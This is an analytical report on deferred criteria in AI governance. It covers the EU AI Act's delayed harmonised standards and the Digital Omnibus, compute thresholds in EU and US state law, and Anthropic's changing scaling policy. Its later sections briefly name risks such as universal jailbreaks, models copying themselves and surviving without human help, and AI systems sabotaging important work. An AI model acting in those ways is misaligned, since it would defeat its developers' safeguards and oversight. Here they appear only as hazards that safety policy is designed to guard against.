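In the autumn of 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up work on the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure" and commits JTC 21 to start preparing the next version as soon as the standards are published. The first versions will therefore be provisional when they are published. That is reasonable for such a young field, but providers will have paid to build their procedures around the first versions by the time the second ones arrive.

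The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reports that the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for them, and that several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed amending the AI Act so that the duties would apply only once the standards were ready. Its explanatory memorandum argues that missing standards and late appointments of national authorities would raise the cost of compliance and slow innovation.

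Under the proposal, the duties would begin some months after the Commission decided that enough standards or other support were available. The proposal also set a backstop date for each of two groups of high-risk systems, when the duties would begin even without a decision. One group is stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring software. The other is systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

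| | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were technical and offered no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for the start date, since a conditional date and a fixed date are two options, and the legislators later chose between them.

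Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both rejected the conditional mechanism, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts. They made the backstop dates the only dates. A deal expected in late April slipped because of a separate dispute over the list of regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June, according to a footnote in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the original duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

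In the recitals, which set out the reasons for a law, the European Union cites legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays. The conditional mechanism served neither aim well. A provider of hiring software might have had only six months' notice of the day its duties began, and that day would have depended on when the Commission declared itself satisfied with the work of two private organisations. Any company that stood to gain from a later start and had experts on the committee would have had a reason to let the drafting go slowly, at least until the backstop date.

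Fixed dates give certainty, but they also mean that the duties can no longer start early. Under the Commission's version, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started to apply around the middle of 2027 if all the standards had been ready by the end of 2026. The fixed dates also remove the guarantee that providers will have a finished standard before they must comply.

### If the standards are late again

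EN 18286 took just under a year from the start of its public consultation, in autumn 2025, to its citation. If the risk management standard moves at the same speed from its May 2026 draft, the Commission will cite it around May 2027. The bias standard, with a consultation planned for September 2026, would follow around September 2027. Providers of hiring software would then have less than three months to adapt to it, compared with about 15 months under the original timetable. One completed standard is a poor basis for a forecast, and the October 2025 measures may shorten the process, but the schedule leaves no room for another long dispute.

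If the standards miss December 2027, the duties begin anyway. The effect on a company depends on the kind of system it sells. Under Article 43, providers of most stand-alone systems assess themselves with or without standards, so they could still sell their systems but would lose the presumption of conformity. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Similarly, the Omnibus lets some manufacturers of regulated products skip the outside check only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements for the AI system. A manufacturer that has only EN 18286 can't meet that condition. Late standards would send more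 companies to the notified bodies, which the member states have also been slow to set up.

Postponement also increases the number of systems that escape the rules. The Act does not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that a provider that has lawfully sold even one copy of a given model before 2 December 2027 can go on selling that model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but no such deadline applies to a private employer's hiring tool.

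The recitals call on the Commission to have the standards or other support in place "in due time", but attach no consequence if it fails. The EU has named an author and set a deadline for these deferred criteria, but so far only the companies waiting for them bear the consequences of a delay. Common specifications are the obvious remedy. A second postponement is also possible, and companies have more reason to hope for one after the first. The law firm Cooley (2026) nevertheless advises its clients to keep preparing.

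### Evidence for a recruitment tool

Suppose a small company sells software that ranks job applicants. In December 2026, a large employer asks how it can be sure the tool will satisfy the AI Act. The company will have to assess its own tool by December 2027, unless it relies on the exemption for older models. Relying on the exemption would mean freezing the design, which few software companies could do for long.

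The company can start with EN 18286, the only standard the European Commission has cited. It would give the company procedures for recording design decisions, testing new versions and following up complaints. The legal benefit has limits. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, but EN 18286 covers quality management, which comes under Article 17. The amended Act refers to a presumption for both sets of provisions, so the Commission evidently wants the standard to count, but the company should check which provisions the citation notice covers. Whatever the notice covers, following EN 18286 won't establish that the rankings are fair.

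The company has to choose its own fairness measure and limit. It might compare the rates at which the tool places men and women in its top tenth, as under the four-fifths rule, but require the lower rate to be at least nine-tenths of the higher. It might instead require the tool to predict job performance equally well for the men and women who are hired. A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other, and the company won't know which the bias standard will favour, if either. To run the tests, it may need to know applicants' ethnicity or disabilities. The Omnibus allows providers to process such data to detect bias if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough.

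Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that companies relying on standards without legal status need to document their reasoning more rigorously. Alongside the results, the file should state which measure the company chose, who set the limit and what they considered. If the eventual standard sets a different limit, the company can compare its old results with the new figure, which it could not do if the file recorded only "passed".

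The employer, however, may ask for something simpler, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. This 2023 international standard covers an organisation's *AI management system*, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certifier assesses the management system, so the certificate is not a test result for any product.

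The difference matters because, under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. One certified company might use a tool that shortlists 20% of the men who apply and 19% of the women. Another might use a tool that shortlists 20% of the men and 12% of the women, and its managers might have recorded the gap, discussed it and accepted it because the tool predicts job performance well. An auditor could object if the second company had never looked at its figures, but the company would not lose its certificate because of the size of the gap alone.

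An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful, because a company that assigns responsibility for bias and reviews its results every quarter is more likely to notice a problem than one that does neither. But the certificate has no special status under the Act. Danish Standards' *Questions from the webinar* says that ISO/IEC 42001 will not provide a presumption of conformity.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could still become the expected evidence. Employers' purchasing departments need yes-or-no questions for suppliers, such as "Do you hold ISO/IEC 42001?" Once a few large employers ask this, suppliers pay for the certificate and advertise it, and consultants and certifiers then have staff trained for the work. An authority that begins inspections in 2028 might find that nearly every serious provider has a certificate, and might treat the lack of one as a warning sign, even though no one had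 shown that certified companies sell fairer tools.

This is a projection, and no authority appears to have taken that last step, but some of the earlier steps are already visible. In July 2026 the British certifier BSI covered ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 and the AI Act together in a webinar, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026). The two standards overlap, so explaining how they relate is fair, but a customer could easily conclude that a certificate for one covers most of what the law requires. ISO/IEC 42001 may also have influenced its European successor. Danish Standards told its webinar audience that the European standard would be based on it, whereas the Commission emphasises that the two have different goals.

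The citation of EN 18286 gives providers a quality management standard with legal standing, which should weaken the case for using the international certificate as a substitute. No standard has yet been cited for bias or accuracy, where employers most want reassurance and a management certificate offers the least.

### Value judgements in a technical committee

Companies complain mainly about uncertainty. Cooley reports that industry and member states worried about duties for which technical standards did not exist. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) bases its recommendations on the difficulties AI providers face. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has an interest in workable standards in both roles.

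Standards bodies and their defenders stress the value of agreement. An article in The European Files argues that collaboration on standards builds trust and that alignment with international standards helps companies that trade across borders. The European consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft EN 18286 from the beginning, is also broadly positive. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports ANEC's view that the standard means stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

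Other civil society groups object to the whole arrangement. Setting a limit on bias in hiring means deciding how much unequal treatment society will accept in return for a tool that employers find useful. Statistical knowledge can help measure the inequality, but not determine how much is tolerable. Critics argue that elected legislators should make such choices, and that the AI Act instead leaves them to a committee dominated by companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it examined represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. Multinationals can pay for the time and travel that participation requires far more easily than charities can.

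The group also complained that outsiders can't check the committee's work, because it publishes neither its minutes nor a list of participants and binds its members to confidentiality. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of a code of conduct that the chair reminds participants of at every meeting.

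The Commission has stronger arguments for relying on a standards committee. It wrote the request for the standards, its officials attend the meetings, and it examines each standard before giving it legal effect. Experts from consumer groups and trade unions also take part. The Act's requirements remain binding whatever the standard contains, and an authority can still prove that a system which follows the standard breaks the law. A single figure for acceptable bias would make little sense in a standard that has to cover exam marking, credit scoring and recruitment. The committee may well leave that number to the provider and standardise only how it is measured and recorded.

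That last possibility answers the objection that engineers will decide how much discrimination is acceptable, but it leaves the decision to the company selling the tool. The provider would choose its own limit, document the choice as a cited standard requires, and be presumed to have complied. For a hiring tool, this seems worse than a limit set in committee, where somebody could at least have argued with it. The Commission could avoid both outcomes by leaving the standard to define the measurements and setting minimum limits for particular uses itself. It would set them in common specifications or guidelines, which it would have to defend in public.

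The Commission's position is weakest on secrecy, because a review at the end of the process doesn't reveal which options the committee rejected or who opposed them. Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She observed in her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), that harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished standards, but it had not decided whether that interest extends to agendas, minutes and the names of participants.

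On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Minutes would show who proposed a limit on bias and why, though not how much bias to accept. Kelly's team tried to find out the same things about the one-in-a-million limit by telephone, without success.

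## How did a temporary computing figure become a legal threshold?

The AI Act gives no number for acceptable bias in hiring software, but it gives one for the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If a developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model belongs in its strictest class. California and New York use a figure ten times higher, 10<sup>26</sup>. President Biden put that figure in an executive order in October 2023 as a placeholder until the Commerce Department worked out something better. Both states wrote it into law after the order was revoked.

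### The "until" clause

Executive Order 14110 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for deciding which models counted, and to update them regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined", companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

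A lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup>, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and fast enough internal connections. Such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at full capacity, or about a month at 40% of capacity.

Another part of the order concerned foreign customers who rent American data centres. It required Commerce to determine which models could assist malicious cyber activity. In the meantime, the order used the amount of computing as a direct proxy for this dangerous ability, which nobody had measured. It treated a model as potentially capable if it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and its developer used a cluster of the size just described.

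The order gives no reason for choosing 10<sup>26</sup>. The number was higher than outside estimates for any model then in use, so the rule would have applied first to the next generation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that also used 10<sup>26</sup>, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A further order, reproduced by CounselStack, directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any action taken under the revoked order that conflicted with the new administration's policy.

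### Counting the operations

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Developers usually estimate the total from two quantities, the number of *parameters* (the values inside a model that training adjusts) and the number of *tokens* (the words and word fragments it is trained on):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters after each prediction takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

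Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is 4% below the American figure and nearly ten times the European one. With 42 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the developer would come under the state laws, although nobody would expect the extra text to make the model noticeably more dangerous.

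A model's total size alone doesn't determine how much computation its training takes, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion at a time, training it on the same text would take 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the European figure. The formula also leaves out some of the arithmetic needed for long texts. It is accurate enough to find the right power of ten, but a developer whose estimate is 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> would need to count more carefully.

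### Into state law

California's first attempt, the Legislature's *SB 1047*, would have required a state agency to update the definition of the models it covered by regulation, by January 2027 and every year after that. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called in his veto statement for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and the state set up an expert working group.

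SB 53, the law that followed in September 2025, still relies on a fixed number. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to an unofficial copy, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The executive order uses the same phrase, but California left out the order's "until" clause.

California did improve the definition in one respect, by counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification along with the original training run. Developers now rely heavily on these later stages, which refine a model, for example by rewarding it for correct answers. The model in the example would need only another 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twenty-fourth of its original training, to cross the threshold. A small firm that adapts someone else's large model is probably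 not covered, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to cross the threshold.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

The legislature made the number harder to change as the bill progressed. Earlier drafts would have let the state's Attorney General revise the definitions by regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, under the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them. A California State Assembly analysis lists these recommendations among a series of amendments, most of which narrowed the bill, for example by limiting the safety frameworks to large developers.

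New York's RAISE Act originally had a stricter definition, covering models that passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), drops the cost test and adopts California's definition, including the later stages of training. It also describes New York as "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", the same words California had used about itself. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

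Copying the definition is practical because a company that sells the same model in both states then has only one to follow. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a patchwork of state definitions would be hard to comply with. It gives the example of a Michigan bill that has no computing threshold and instead tests whether a company spent $100 million or more over the past year, and at least $5 million on one model. But New York adopted 10<sup>26</sup> for consistency, so its choice adds no evidence that the number is right.

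### Europe's lower figure

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are supposed to establish with suitable tools and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

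The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It would do so by *delegated act*, a measure the Commission adopts itself, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Several governments and experts have asked the Commission to change the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, asked for 10<sup>26</sup>, on the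 grounds that the existing figure might cover less capable models than legislators had intended.

Nine months later the Commission had still not committed itself. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the 2023 figure within months. The published text of Article 51 still gave 10<sup>25</sup> in September 2026, the month after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. Member states' representatives on the EU's AI Board met on 18 November to review technological developments, but the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no new threshold. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any amendment by then.

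Officials have meanwhile based other rules on the figure. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes draft guidelines from 2025 on companies that modify someone else's model. If the modification took more than a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the company would be presumed to be the provider of a systemic-risk model, with all the associated duties. The EU's AI Office assumed that no existing modification was that large. Even so, anyone who wants to change the 10<sup>25</sup> figure now has to consider the effect on the one-third threshold for modifications.

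### What the count leaves out

The legal figures exclude the computing that a model uses to answer a question, which can vary greatly. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> for the 400-billion-parameter model, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. If the model first writes out 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as many operations and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training total stays the same. Bengio and colleagues report that this kind of reasoning has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

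The two state laws explicitly count the later stages of training, so in those laws these stages are a smaller gap than critics sometimes suggest. But in reinforcement learning, a model may generate many attempts at a problem, most of which the developer discards, and neither definition specifies whether the discarded attempts count. Including them could put a model that is otherwise 4% below the threshold over it.

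A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method known as *distillation*. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in this way takes 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a fifth of the European figure. On a plain reading, the state definitions do not count the operations used to train the large model, although the small one may owe much of its ability to that training.

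Finally, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls steeply from year to year. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations needed, and some from better training methods, which reduce it. If the training operations needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> three years later, which is below both thresholds.

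Yet most of the pressure in Europe is to raise the figure. Companies train larger models every year, so more of them pass 10<sup>25</sup>, including some that are no longer among the best. A regulator who wants to watch only the leading developers should raise the threshold as budgets grow, while one who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should lower it as methods improve. Article 51 lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for an amendment, without indicating that they may call for opposite changes to the threshold.

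California's SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier", which suggests that the computing threshold should rise. The law's findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation. Tracking the frontier is defensible for a transparency law, but a model could leave the law's scope without having become any safer.

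### The case for a crude filter

Computing still has some use as a criterion. Bengio and colleagues find that more computing in initial training still improves models, so a very large training run is a reason to examine a model more closely. A developer also knows the approximate total before training begins, because it has to choose the number of parameters and tokens and reserve the chips, whereas tests of dangerous abilities can only start once there is a model to test.

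SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, in its yearly review, to consider these same qualities in any replacement: whether developers could tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple that would be to determine, and whether outsiders could verify it. Michigan's spending test meets these standards fairly well, but its coverage would change with chip prices even if training methods stayed the same.

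Verification is the weakest of the three for computing as well. An outsider can apply the formula only with the parameter and token counts, which leading companies seldom publish. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use. In principle, inspectors could check these claims against chips, electricity bills and data-centre logs, but they would need access to them.

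The federal government has moved towards testing capabilities instead. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, bases its definition of a "covered frontier model" on cyber capabilities, which officials are to assess through a classified benchmarking process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order left the definition to be written within 60 days, by 1 August 2026. The 2023 order, by contrast, gave companies a number to use while they waited for a definition. Companies are asked to let the government examine covered models for 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, but participation is voluntary. A capability test is closer to what the government cares about than a count of operations, but it is harder to plan around because a developer can't be sure of the result before training. The public also can't check a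 classified benchmark.

A computing threshold therefore works best as a first filter, with some other way to catch the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can classify a capable model that falls below 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The definitions in California and New York have no equivalent, so a model trained with 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is outside both laws, however capable it is.

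### Who can change the number

| Rule | Figure | How it can change | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Commerce Secretary defines new conditions and updates them regularly | A proposed rule kept the figure; order revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Commission amends it by delegated act "when necessary" | Several proposals, apparently no amendment |
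| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Department of Technology recommends changes every year; legislature decides | First review under way |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | State office reports every year from 2028, with any recommended updates; legislature decides | Law not yet in force |

The Commission can change its figure "when necessary" without new legislation, but it has no deadline and decides for itself when a change is necessary. California sets a date for review but gives its reviewers no power to act. The vetoed SB 1047 would have combined an annual deadline with an agency able to issue regulations, and was better designed on this point than the law that replaced it. New York's office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider further reporting requirements, but the act includes no explicit power to change the definition.

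California's review will be the first real test of these clauses. The California Department of Technology invited comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026 on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the review's deadline. The department has to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and must align with any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress borrowed California's figure, as New York did, the department would have to treat the federal figure as a reason to keep California's.

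## What did AI developers promise to define later, and did they?

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to write safety frameworks, but mostly lets them decide which abilities are dangerous and what to do about them. Some developers had already been publishing such decisions for up to two years when the law passed in September 2025. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic specified safeguards for its existing models and for the next, more dangerous level, and promised to define further levels before it needed them.

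Anthropic implemented the safeguards it had specified. But in March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each further level in advance, and in February 2026 it stopped trying to list the safeguards that future models would need. It gave reasons both times, some of them good.

### How a conditional commitment works

The policy started from what Anthropic (2026) calls a conditional or "if-then" commitment. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer must have a stated set of safeguards in place. For instance, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must have filters that block such help and enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model.

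A conditional commitment lets people who disagree about the danger agree on a rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help anyone make a weapon can accept the rule because they expect it never to apply. But outsiders can check the commitment only if it includes a threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, the required safeguards, and a consequence if the safeguards aren't ready.

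Anthropic (2023) organised its commitments into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as chess programs and required nothing. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

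Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had to put it through intensive *red-teaming*, in which experts try to get dangerous behaviour out of it. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause training or delay the release.

For ASL-4, Anthropic offered only early guesses. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover pathogens that already exist, ASL-4 covered models that nobody had built. Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it" and expected any detailed definition to become outdated soon. It promised instead to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, the ASL-5 evaluations before it trained an ASL-4 model, and so on.

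ASL-4 was therefore a deferred criterion, but unlike most, it had a deadline and someone responsible for writing it. The deadline was also well chosen, because it would arrive when the company's models became dangerous enough to need the criterion, whereas a calendar date might have come too early or too late.

### From preset tests to an affirmative case

Anthropic revised most of the scheme in October 2024. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used "ASL" only for a set of safeguards, no longer for a kind of model, and separately listed the capability thresholds that determined when each set applied.

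Anthropic changed its autonomy threshold to a "checkpoint". If a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparations, but would not automatically have to apply stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The changelog gives only this conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether the company learned something about the risk or merely changed its mind. The original threshold was a placeholder, and Anthropic replaced it after 13 months, before other people's rules came to depend on it as they did on the one-in-a-million figure.

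Anthropic also stopped committing to particular tests that its board had approved in advance. Instead, it would make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Suppose the old threshold on a test of weapons knowledge was 50%, and a new model scores 45%. Under a preset test, the model needs no new safeguards because it is below the threshold. To make an affirmative case, the company has to explain why a model that scores 45% isn't dangerous, and why it won't become dangerous when somebody finds a better way of prompting it. If the experts can't settle the question, the safeguards apply.

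This made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Under a fixed pass mark, the same uncertain results might have allowed a release without those safeguards. On this point, version 2.0 was a fairly demanding refinement.

Version 2.0 was also weaker in that Anthropic removed several numbers, including a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. The company measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in training methods. If a developer sets its warning sign at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expects danger, and tests its models at every fourfold increase, a model that narrowly misses the warning sign can grow fourfold before the next test and still be about a third below the danger point (4/6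 is about 0.67). Anthropic dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. It also allowed six months of accumulated improvements between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than improve their tests.

Both reasons are plausible. But anyone could check whether a sixfold buffer was large enough for tests at every fourfold increase, and "sufficiently far below" allows no such check by people outside the company.

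Anthropic put off three more definitions in version 2.0. It was still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4. It would wait until a model reached the autonomy checkpoint to give more detail on the safeguards for AI that automates AI research. It also listed cyberattacks among the abilities that needed investigation, with thresholds and safeguards to follow in a later version.

### The missing ASL-4 evaluations

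Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, supplied the first of those definitions. It described two thresholds that would require more than ASL-3 safeguards. A model would reach one if it could substantially help a state with moderate resources develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other if it could dramatically speed up AI development. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards and planned to explain what those were "in a future update".

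In the same version, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Anthropic said the promise added needless complexity because capability thresholds do not group neatly into levels. A model might be close to dangerous in biology but far from it in AI research, which would make the "next level" unclear. The company promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards, and to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

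That explains why Anthropic stopped grouping the thresholds, but not why it could not publish tests for each one in advance. The new deadline was also later. Under the 2023 promise, outsiders would have seen the tests for ASL-4 while the company's models were still at ASL-2. The new promise let the company wait to describe the safeguards for a threshold until just before it trained a model that crossed it, which would leave critics little time to respond.

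Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 less than eight weeks later. That day, the online publication Obsolete reported that the company had treated the model as needing ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4, which it had once promised to do (Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). Anthropic still announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. It could only do this by comparing the model with thresholds described in words, because it had never published the promised evaluations.

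A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete acknowledged this but replied that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign" evaluations, which were still missing. Obsolete also corrected its story to note that, although the company's main version history did not highlight the change, a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. The word "quietly" in the headline is therefore only partly fair.

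Anthropic did not break a rule in force on the day of release, but it is harder to say whether it broke the original promise. The 2023 deadline was the training of an ASL-3 model, not its release, and a model ready for customers in May had probably been in training before the end of March. If so, the deadline passed while the promise was still in force.

The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward, because it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against theft by its own most capable employees. Anthropic reasons that the main biological threat comes from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get it through a *universal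 jailbreak*, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft. This may well be right, but relaxing the standard so soon before having to meet it is likely to make people suspect that Anthropic couldn't have met the old one.

### Strong arguments in place of lists

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, giving three reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, the US government had come to prioritise competitiveness over safety rules. Third, the higher levels might require safeguards that no company could build alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes SL5, RAND's highest security level for AI models, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

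Anthropic writes that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The criterion would also have been circular, since the company's safeguards would have counted as adequate because they were the ones it had.

Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, which list no controls, a developer should make a "strong argument" that particular people, or the AI systems themselves, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Three of the four thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, show the difference.

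| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument covering individuals and small teams |
| AI replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
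| AI systems that people rely on heavily could sabotage important work | Report on their abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that they will not do so with catastrophic effect |

Anthropic also began to publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. The Roadmap lists goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal is to find ways of testing its safeguards that work better than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting flaws.

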